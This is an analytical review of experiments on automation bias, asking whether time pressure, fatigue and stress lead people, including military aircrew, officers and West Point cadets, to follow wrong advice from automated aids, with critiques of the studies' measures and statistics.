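The claim that deadlines increase use of automation goes back to experiments by Stephen Rice and others in the late 2000s. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it otherwise. Rice and his colleagues thought deadlines might reduce people's tendency to ignore good automation.

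The study by Boussemart and colleagues at MIT is closer to military planning. Sixteen people, most of them students, matched Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a plan. In the easier condition, they had five minutes. In the harder one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of using the automation more often were twice as high in the harder condition (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the sequences of actions people used to solve the problem nor the quality of their plans changed significantly.

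However, the new orders added work as well as reducing the time available. People who have to plan twice have two chances to use the software. The researchers checked that people used it equally often in the first three and a half minutes of both conditions, but this does not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the extra planning. A fairer comparison would give both groups the new orders and only one group a tight deadline.

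The study also provides no evidence about wrong advice. The software's plans were usually not the best possible, but they always met the fixed constraints, such as the type of warhead, and participants knew this, so using such a plan could be sensible. The participant with the best score in the harder condition thought the algorithm was good enough, asked it for a plan after the orders changed, and then altered only one pair of missiles. Other participants refused to use an algorithm that they did not know and that the instructions described as suboptimal. The experimenters observed that the change of orders affected these participants most.

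Rosbach and colleagues measured use of advice more finely. They divided the distance between a pathologist's unaided and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's figure. A score of 0 means the pathologist kept their unaided estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's figure. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

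The score is flawed because it ignores whether an estimate moves toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI figure of 40% and then answers 20% still scores 0.33. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, the score could rise without any extra reliance on the AI.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the data with a regression that, unlike the score, takes account of direction. The AI's figure again had more influence under the countdown, but slightly less than the pathologists' own first estimates. Pathologists with more professional experience, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. The regression is better evidence than the score, but it may still overstate the AI's influence, because a hasty first estimate is a poor guide to what the same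 person would answer on a second look without the AI.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes the largest of the recent tests, with 129 participants. They saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The system's answers improved accuracy most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found no significant effects, perhaps because participants did so well without help.

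A system's advice can improve accuracy more under time pressure even if people are no readier to follow it. Suppose a person sides with the system in exactly half of all disagreements, whatever the time limit, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the system's. If 20% of their first answers are wrong, the advice improves their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. If haste raises the share of wrong first answers to 30%, the improvement is about 11 points, because there are more mistakes to correct.

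Rieger and colleagues found that people depended no more on the aid with five seconds than with ten. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of how much people rely on AI tools, nonetheless treats the link between deadlines and reliance as settled, citing "robust evidence" that includes the pathology and face-matching experiments. The paper uses this link to validate its measure, arguing that a valid measure should give higher scores to people who have one hour for a programming task than to people who have four.

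### Acceptance of wrong advice

The clearest support for the claim that deadlines make people accept more wrong advice comes from a study of drone control, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024). Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they were worse at judging when to follow the aid. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was because people detected fewer of the aid's errors.

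Displays in the experiment that showed more of the reasoning behind the advice helped people use the aid accurately, but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time limit. This is a problem for designers who hope explanations will protect operators, because people need time to read them.

Even this result does not show that the deadline increased the bias itself. People had advice under both time limits, and with 12 seconds they would probably also be worse at choosing a vehicle without it. It is unclear how much of the drop in error detection this explains.

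The pathology experiment did have an unaided baseline, and it showed no increase under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. But with so few reversals, a real effect could easily go undetected. Even if all the judgments were independent, the data would be compatible with time pressure raising or lowering the 7% rate by about four percentage points.

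Rosbach and colleagues argue that the countdown made the bias more severe, because the overturned estimates were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They reported no significance test for this difference. With 19 cases in each condition and standard deviations of around 20 points, a gap this large could well be due to chance.

Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more wrong answers when they saw the faces for less time. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell under all three time limits, but people did not accept significantly more of its wrong answers as the time got shorter. The system made only two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs. That is too few to measure any individual's tendency to accept wrong answers, and it gives only 258 decisions per time limit for the whole sample.

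It is also unclear whether such errors are automation bias. The faces disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants could check it only against their memory. Someone who had seen two strangers for two seconds had little contrary evidence to ignore.

Researchers have interpreted the 2020 luggage experiments differently. Salatino and colleagues cite them as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance on automation, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. The participants' agreement supports Salatino and colleagues' claim only if they agreed with more wrong recommendations when they had 4.5 seconds than when they had 9.

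| Claim about deadlines | Evidence for it | No effect found |
|---|---|---|
| They lower accuracy | Rieger and Manzey on luggage, when advice came first; Rieger and colleagues; Tatasciore and Loft; Rosbach and colleagues, without AI | Boussemart and colleagues; Rieger and Manzey on medical images, with a reliable aid |
| They increase use of the aid | Rice and colleagues; Boussemart and colleagues; Rosbach and colleagues; Hua and colleagues | Rieger and colleagues |
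| They increase acceptance of wrong advice | Tatasciore and Loft | Rosbach and colleagues; Hua and colleagues |

Meta-analysis has not settled whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis of clinical studies, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, which found that wrong advice made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%. The figure does not show whether time pressure adds to the effect. Rosbach and colleagues call the evidence on time pressure mixed and suggest that its effect may depend on the task.

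### Why the results differ

The difficulty of the task is one likely reason. Tunstall and Rice varied both the deadline and how hard the targets were to find (*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, 2013). Complying with a reliable aid under time pressure helped people less when the targets were easy to find. The luggage task of Rieger and colleagues was fairly easy. People working alone were right 88.3% of the time, more often than the aid, so participants had little reason to rely on it, however little time they had.

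Rieger and colleagues also point out that the earlier studies used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people no choice but to follow the aid. A screener given five seconds instead of ten has to hurry but can still search. If the deadline rules out any search, the aid is the only source of information. The design of such an experiment almost guarantees high reliance, and following the aid may be the best anyone could do.

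The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their decision. They switched to the AI's answer more often when they had more time. The paper suggests that people in a hurry stay with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's recommendation or their own decision. In the face-matching experiment, the time limit applied to looking at the faces, not to considering the advice.

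The order in which a system presents information therefore matters. A deadline may make people stick with advice they see first, or stop them from using advice that comes later, even when it is right. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but also led people to disregard correct advice more often.

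Checking automated advice can take money as well as time. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people assigning unmanned vehicles could verify an aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. When a decision carried a high risk, they checked more often and rejected more wrong advice. So people seem to weigh the expense of checking against the consequences of a mistake. Displays that explained the aid's advice led people to verify it less, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

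Higher stakes do not always have this effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide. They also tended to resist wrong advice less, but that difference was not statistically significant. Across the experiment, people who took longer rejected more advice, both right and wrong. However, they chose how long to take, and those who already doubted the advice may have taken longer, so this does not show that extra time makes people more critical.

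People may also fail to check automated advice even when checking is easy. The students in Skitka's flight task had the gauges and the map on the same screen as the aid's instructions, and knew that the gauges and map were always right. They could verify an instruction with little more than a glance, but on average they still followed about four of the six wrong instructions.

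## What does stress add to time pressure?

People can be exhausted, overloaded or afraid even when they have plenty of time. Combat tends to bring these conditions together, but each may affect the use of an automated aid differently. Few experiments have varied any of them while people worked with an aid, and most of those studied sleep loss. They give little support to the common belief that people rely more on automation when under stress.

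| Stressor | Example | Likely effect on attention and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One minute to decide whether to fire | People work faster and skip checks |
| Workload | A dozen aircraft to follow at once | People forget what they have checked and leave some displays unread |
| Fatigue | A watch that begins after 20 hours awake | Attention lapses, though people who know they are tired may take more care |
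| Threat | An aircraft that may be about to attack | Attention narrows to a few cues |
| Moral stakes | An aircraft that may be carrying civilians | People check more, or let the machine take the responsibility |

In naval air defence, workload can interfere with checking. On the ship displays of the early 1990s, an officer who wanted to know whether an aircraft was descending had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract its current altitude of 10,000. He might be following three or four other aircraft in the same minute. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, add that stress reduces both working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind, and the number of cues people attend to. An automated label such as "hostile" is tempting to accept because using it requires almost no memory.

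It follows that overload and fatigue should make over-reliance on an aid worse, and writers on medical AI often say so. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists overload and fatigue among the conditions that worsen over-reliance. Both are general discussions of medical AI, and neither tests the claim.

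Even less evidence exists on threat and moral stakes. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment where checking cost money, people checked more when a decision carried a high risk, but no one's life depended on their decisions.

### Lost sleep

Studies that didn't involve automated aids give some reason to expect tired people to handle wrong advice badly. *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (University of Texas at Austin, 2009) reports a test of 49 West Point cadets, 21 of whom went without sleep between two sessions a day apart. Sleep loss impaired the kind of fast categorisation that soldiers need to tell an enemy from a civilian. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory study at Washington State University, which found that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected, and a wrong recommendation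 from a usually reliable aid is almost always unexpected.

The clearest experiment with an aid found the opposite. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. When a fault occurred, an alarm went off and the aid displayed a diagnosis. For half the students, it also offered to carry out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal gauges and graphs for ten seconds each. They had practised for four hours and passed a test, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

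The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received this diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. Evidence against the diagnosis was available and the students could interpret it, since their first diagnosis was right more than 90% of the time without the aid.

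The tired students also checked more, opening 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the daytime students. They took 22.7 seconds to order a repair, instead of 19.6. Among the daytime students, the nine who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened every relevant reading. The seven who accepted it had opened 61.5% on average, which looks like the weak form of automation bias.

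The psychologists' explanation is that the students knew they were sleepy and put extra effort into their main task. But at night the students were slower at a secondary task, and those with the more automated aid had more trouble when they had to diagnose faults by hand again. The psychologists also suspected that tired people take this extra care mainly when their overall workload is low.

The result is fragile. An exact test on the counts of seven and one gives a p-value of about 0.04, but one more error in the night group would have raised it to 0.11. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

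Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulated system in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* to study the effect of time of day without keeping anyone awake. They tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The early group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, and took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one. But when the aid was wrong, there was no reliable difference between the groups in how many repairs were correct. Across both groups, only 17% were correct, compared with 66% later, when the aid was unavailable.

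Training may explain why extra checking helped in Berlin but not in Clegg and colleagues' study. Their participants had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction on the system and a five-minute practice, so many may have opened the right readings without knowing how to interpret them. In a separate task without an aid, operators who were busy steering noticed 64% of the red warning lights in the early morning, compared with 85% in the afternoon. People who prioritize their main task in this way could make fewer commission errors but still miss more elsewhere on the screen.

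Of these experiments, only a US Navy study by Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested military personnel using an aid. Thirty-six service members searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three. The aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator had to accept or reject each one. Some of the circles were wrong, at a rate the Navy keeps secret.

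Operators accepted 26.8% of the false cues when alert, 21.2% after midnight and 23.1% the next morning. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change and no change, was 1.01, so the data fit both about equally well, although Smith and colleagues report no difference. Operators rejected about a fifth of the correct cues throughout, and those data fit no change nearly ten times better than a change.

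Tired operators became worse at judging whether their own reports were correct, mainly because they gave higher confidence ratings to false ones. This could matter in practice because commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

The Navy experiment cannot show how much of this was automation bias. No operator worked without the aid while tired, and operators made so many false reports without it that they might have marked some of the falsely cued objects anyway. The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm fatigue did. Operators took an average of 103 minutes in the alert session with the aid and 73 in the final session, possibly because they had become more skilled or because they were rushing.

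None of the three experiments varied the time limit, although the Berlin result suggests that it could be decisive. The tired students avoided errors by spending about three more seconds on each diagnosis, and a crew with a short deadline may not have those seconds. To find out, a test would have to combine the two stressors:

Combined effect = (B<sub>tired</sub> − B<sub>rested</sub> with little time) − (B<sub>tired</sub> − B<sub>rested</sub> with ample time)

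Suppose that B, the excess commission error, is 20 percentage points for rested people and 10 for tired people when they have ample time, but 25 and 40 when they have little. Fatigue then reduces the bias by 10 points when there is time to check and increases it by 15 when there is not, a difference of 25 points. Evaluators who tested tired crews only at a leisurely pace would wrongly conclude that fatigue reduces the bias in combat, where time is short.

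### The US Navy's programme on decisions under stress

The largest military effort on this subject, the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS), followed two opposite errors. The commander of the frigate USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and did not engage it, and members of his crew died. The captain of the Vincennes judged an airliner to be a threat and shot it down. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress had contributed to the second error, and the Navy set up TADMUS to study how stress affects such decisions and how to reduce the harm.

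The researchers built a simulator of an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, where officers track nearby ships and aircraft and decide how to respond. Two of its six linked stations were for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who make the main decisions. The other four were for the people who give them information on identity, electronic signals and the air picture.

The scenarios described in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) were set in the Persian Gulf, where 120 to 180 ships and aircraft could be present in the background at once. Countries that began as friendly had reasons to change sides, and friendly and hostile forces had some of the same equipment. One or more unidentified aircraft or ships would approach and ignore warnings. The researchers varied the workload and the ambiguity. Many scenarios ended with the aircraft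 flying away, as often happens in such encounters at sea.

That realism made scoring difficult. There was no correct outcome to compare with the team's decision, so the researchers scored the steps leading up to the decision, such as whether the team issued warnings on time and used all its sources of information. Observers of ten pilot teams recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall situation (33), followed by failing to act on what a teammate had reported (21). Because the quality of the four supporting members varied so much, the researchers decided to fill those places with naval personnel working for them.

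Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of experienced officers in four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. They counted errors that could lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14 and the range was 9 to 22. Officers carried out only half the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most errors were failures to act, such as taking no defensive measures when an aircraft had come within range to fire.

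These were not omission errors in the sense used for automation bias, because the officers did not make them by relying on an alert that did not sound. Hutchins and colleagues give no error count for calm scenarios, so it is unclear how much stress contributed to the errors. The figures do show that experienced officers can miss half of their required actions when they have too much to follow, so a test of an aid on such officers would need an unaided baseline.

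*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the decision aid that the programme developed in response. Its designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so the aid mostly rearranged data that the ship already had. One display plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, with an arrow showing whether it was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes crew had got wrong. Another listed the actions due at each distance and marked those already taken. A third showed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it.

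Eight expert teams each completed two scenarios with the aid and two without. When they had the aid, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the aid 66% of the time. The officers made less use of a panel of coloured squares that showed how closely a contact matched known threats. The designers dropped the panel from the next version because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

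This is good evidence that a clearer display helps overloaded officers, but we can learn little from it about automation bias. The aid's priority rankings and threat assessments could both be wrong, yet Morrison and colleagues mention no planted errors in their test. A test would also need to count defensive actions against harmless aircraft, like the airliner the Vincennes shot down.

### Experienced commanders without an aid

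*The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) reports a test of 29 Israeli Air Force commanders over 74 sessions in a training simulator. The commanders defended against an air attack by sending waiting or airborne fighters to intercept the intruders. The researchers varied whether the display was complete and whether decision time was limited. None of the commanders received AI advice, so the study didn't test whether senior officers can check such advice under a short deadline.

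Time pressure usually impaired performance. Complete information usually improved it, but mid-level field commanders did no better with it when time was short. The top strategic commanders changed their earlier decisions less often than the field commanders.

The worrying result for automation bias is that field commanders gained nothing from additional information they had no time to use. Designers often assume that an operator will catch a bad recommendation if the contrary evidence is on the screen. An officer who, like the top commanders, rarely reverses a decision will not change course with every new report, but may also stick with a wrong recommendation once he has acted on it.

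Experience may also help people handle time pressure. In *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit*, Freeman, Cohen and Thompson had 41 airline pilots decide whether and when to divert to another airport. The most experienced pilots adjusted most to the time available, diverting early when it was short and later or not at all when it was plentiful. More experienced pilots also made more effort to fill gaps in their information and test their assumptions. Those habits should help against wrong advice, but the experiment did not include any.

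### Producing stress and confirming it

Exercise staff can raise the workload safely by adding contacts, radio traffic and interruptions, and can create ambiguity by giving friendly and hostile forces similar equipment. Fatigue needs more precautions. Smith and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, let participants withdraw without penalty, watched them through the night and made sure someone who was awake took them home. Threat is the hardest to produce because staff cannot let a crew believe that its mistakes will kill someone, although noise, smoke, simulated casualties and a superior officer looking on can make people anxious.

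Staff also need to confirm that the stress occurred, because a result of "no effect" means little if the stressed group was comfortable. It also helps to change one condition at a time. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* describes an experiment in which people who had missed a night's sleep found even a low-stress task more stressful than rested people did, so an exercise that adds a mild threat late at night changes both threat and fatigue.

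Heart rate is easy to record continuously and can show when in a scenario a person reacted. But it also rises with movement, heat and caffeine, so it is much more useful for someone sitting at a console than for a soldier carrying a pack. Cortisol, a hormone that testers can measure in saliva, is less sensitive to a brief burst of movement. Its level peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event, though, so testers cannot use it to tell which of several decisions caused the rise. Cortisol also falls over the course of a normal day, so a difference between a morning group and an evening group could be due to the time of day rather than the exercise.

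Participants' ratings are a cheaper measure. The Navy programme used NASA's Task Load Index, which asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. The index measures workload rather than fear, and it does not identify the cause of a high score. Workload ratings can rise even when the task stays the same, as they did when the Berlin students repeated at night a task they had done by day.

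People may also answer such questions carelessly. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, sleepiness ratings after each session matched those from before it in all but three cases, though sessions often lasted more than an hour. The work may not have made people sleepier, or they may have repeated their earlier answers. As a second check, the researchers used a wristband that tracked movement, which can show lost sleep but not anxiety. Using a model of sleep and the body clock, it estimated that alertness had fallen from 83 out of 100 on the first morning to 58 on the second. The researchers excluded five people because they could not confirm that those people had stayed awake.

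Observers can judge behaviour that instruments miss, such as an officer who stops answering teammates or stares at one aircraft, but it is difficult to get observers to agree. When Hutchins and colleagues had three naval experts count errors, the experts ranked the results in nearly the same order, but they may not have identified the same errors. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, call adequate agreement a major challenge. For the programme's last phase, they redesigned the scoring form and gave raters shared criteria and a notebook to consult. They also planned to estimate one officer's mental effort from pupil size, which an eye tracker would record 250 times a second. Pupils respond to light as well as effort, so this works best when the screen's brightness is steady.

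Even a stressor that passes these checks may be mild by military standards. The sonar operators in the study by Smith and colleagues worked in a soundproof booth and could watch television or play video games between the night sessions. On a real mission, they would first have spent hours on the water launching and monitoring the underwater vehicles that collect the images. They might then have started their search cold, wet and tired, on a noisy, moving vessel. They would probably have had coffee, though, whereas the study allowed no caffeine.

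## Do cadets and officers follow wrong advice against the clock?

Most participants in the deadline experiments were civilians. Cadets and officers might do better because they have trained for military decisions, or worse because they have learned to act fast and trust their equipment. Cadets at West Point followed an algorithm's wrong advice about half as often as young members of the public, but this may be because they were better at the task. In Brussels, cadets and officers made wrong decisions more often when an AI recommended them, and a shorter time limit did not increase this effect.

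### Friend or enemy within ten seconds

The West Point task came from an earlier survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. The test went as follows:

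1. Respondents did five practice rounds with a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, five in easier rounds and five in harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.
3. After each answer, a message usually gave the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.
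4. Respondents saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

The "algorithm" was just a sentence on the screen, and its advice was randomly right about half the time, regardless of how well tested the message made it sound. In about one in nine rounds, respondents received no advice and could not revise their answer, so the experiment did not measure how often people change their minds unprompted.

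People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A changed answer can be a correction or a new mistake, so these rates do not measure how often the advice misled people.

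In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to West Point cadets. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in exchange for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers' main analysis covers only the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, because the picture in the harder rounds did not show enough to check the advice. Cadets changed a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). By the researchers' count, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They concluded that cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, which was the more common error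 in both groups.

### What the percentages count

About half of those rounds contained right advice, so nobody could make a commission error in them. The paper's regression excludes them. It uses 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The estimated rate of following wrong advice is 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These rates are about twice as high as the others mainly because the denominator is about half as large.

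Even these rates include some rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, that person already agreed with the wrong advice, so it could not have changed a right answer. Cadets averaged 77% in practice and the public 52%, which gives a rough idea of how many people started out right.

| Rounds counted | Cadets who switched to wrong advice | Public who switched to wrong advice |
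|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate from practice scores) | about 10% | about 35% |

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because the 44% almost certainly includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answers. If about half the advice was right, 44% of all rounds is nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with right advice. Only someone whose first answer was wrong can reject right advice, and it is hard to believe that cadets who scored 77% in practice started out wrong that often.

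Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when someone changes their answer to match it, which would produce this result. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. But if it also counts people who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it, it does not show that cadets often reject good advice, or that aversion is more common than automation bias.

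### Were the public guessing?

The public scored 52% on a two-way choice, barely better than chance, even with clear pictures and unlimited time. If people either recognised an aircraft or guessed, the share they recognised would be twice their score minus 100%, which is 4% for the public and 54% for the cadets. Lucky guesses would then make up 48 of every 52 right answers from the public and 23 of every 77 from the cadets.

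Giving up a guess is not automation bias, and guessing could explain the whole difference between the groups. Suppose that nobody gave up an answer they knew, and that people in both groups gave up a lucky guess 38% of the time:

Rate of following wrong advice = share right by luck × share of lucky guesses given up

Public: 48% × 38% = 18.2%

Cadets: 23% × 38% = 8.7%

The model's result for the cadets is very close to the 8.3% in the regression. The model is crude and fits the response to right advice less well. It predicts that the public would switch to right advice in about 18% of cases, but the published counts suggest about 10%. Still, the model shows that the cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could recognise the aircraft.

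The groups still differ after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill. If everyone had guessed by tossing a coin in each round, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The standard deviation of the public's scores was 25 points, so most of the variation was luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of any real difference in skill.

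Skill did matter in the full nine-country survey. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after seeing the algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether these changes corrected a mistake or created one. Among people with low practice scores, only about half of the changes were corrections for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

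### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, but the experiment did not compare cadets with and without this training.

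The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets came from one country and the public from nine. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. The cadets also had a professional reason to care about telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so they may have tried harder.

The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not matter much, because aircraft are as hard to recognise as before and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason holds for the pictures, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could have changed a lot in those years. The researchers attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the spread of AI tools since 2022. American civilian students tested in 2025 would have made a better comparison.

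The cadets knew more about AI, scoring an average of 0.53 out of 1 on a two-question quiz, compared with 0.27 for the public. But in the regression, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice, so these measures do not explain why West Point cadets might be less likely to do so.

The cadets had mixed attitudes to AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Cadets were also more worried than the public that AI is dangerous, but more of them found it exciting and saw many beneficial uses for it. The combined trust scores were almost equal, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public.

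Kahn and colleagues put more weight on how cadets responded to the description of the adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the message said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. They changed their answers about as often for a human adviser (6.1%) as for an algorithm (6.5%). The public responded little to either distinction. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' responses as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy.

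In this experiment, the label did not indicate which kind of adviser was more accurate, since both were right about half the time. The percentages also combine right and wrong advice. Outside the laboratory, a well-tested system usually deserves more trust, but officers also need to know what the tests found, which Patriot crews never learned in training.

The switching rates are uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures and does not explain the difference. Its overall rates in this comparison are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its summary tables give 14% and 23%. Cadets changed their answers much less often in both sets.

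Even if training explains the result, the finding may not apply to the rest of the armed forces. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers in mid-career or later.

### What the time limit could not show

Neither survey isolates the effect of the deadline. In the harder rounds, respondents had seven seconds instead of ten, one of the three features was completely hidden, and they had already done five rounds. In the nine-country survey, they changed their answers after the algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds. Any of these three differences could explain the increase. With a feature hidden, taking the advice may also have been sensible. The main comparison between cadets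 and the public excludes these rounds, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the deadline.

The time limits applied to the first answer, which participants gave before they saw any advice. Neither paper describes a limit on the decision to revise that answer, but an air-defence crew has to decide whether to believe the system's label before time runs out.

One of Kahn and colleagues' hypotheses was that officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians, partly because fast-moving combat encourages them to delegate decisions. A 12-minute survey cannot reproduce that pressure, so the cadets' good result does not count against that hypothesis.

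The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also could not measure omission errors. Respondents had to identify every aircraft before they heard from the adviser, so they never had to notice something the adviser had missed.

### Aircrew judging proposals from drones

In a French experiment, the time limit started after the machine made its proposal, as it would on most military equipment. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a fighter at low altitude in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target. The aircrew saw a picture with a statement about the target's position relative to a reference point, and had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were wrong.

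On the first flight, the aircrew made errors on about half of the proposals. They would have been wrong half the time if they were guessing because they couldn't check the proposals in ten seconds while flying, but also if they were accepting every proposal, possibly without trying to check them. Separate error rates for right and wrong proposals would show which was happening, but Hurault and colleagues report only the total.

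After that flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more proposals, with feedback after each one. The other 22 had no training. When everyone flew again a day later, the trained group made errors on 25% of proposals and the untrained group on 43%. The trained group also responded faster, in an average of 6.0 seconds compared with 7.1 for the untrained group.

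The trained aircrew must have rejected at least half of the wrong proposals. Half of all the proposals were wrong, so accepting more than half of those would have produced an error rate above 25% even with no other mistakes. So less than an hour of practice can make people much better at checking one kind of claim under a deadline. This fits the suspicion that the West Point cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft, and it suggests that practice in checking an aid's output may help more than general lessons about AI.

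However, the experiment included proposals in every condition, so it does not show how much the drones' wrong statements misled people. Everyone also had the same ten seconds, so it does not show the effect of time pressure either.

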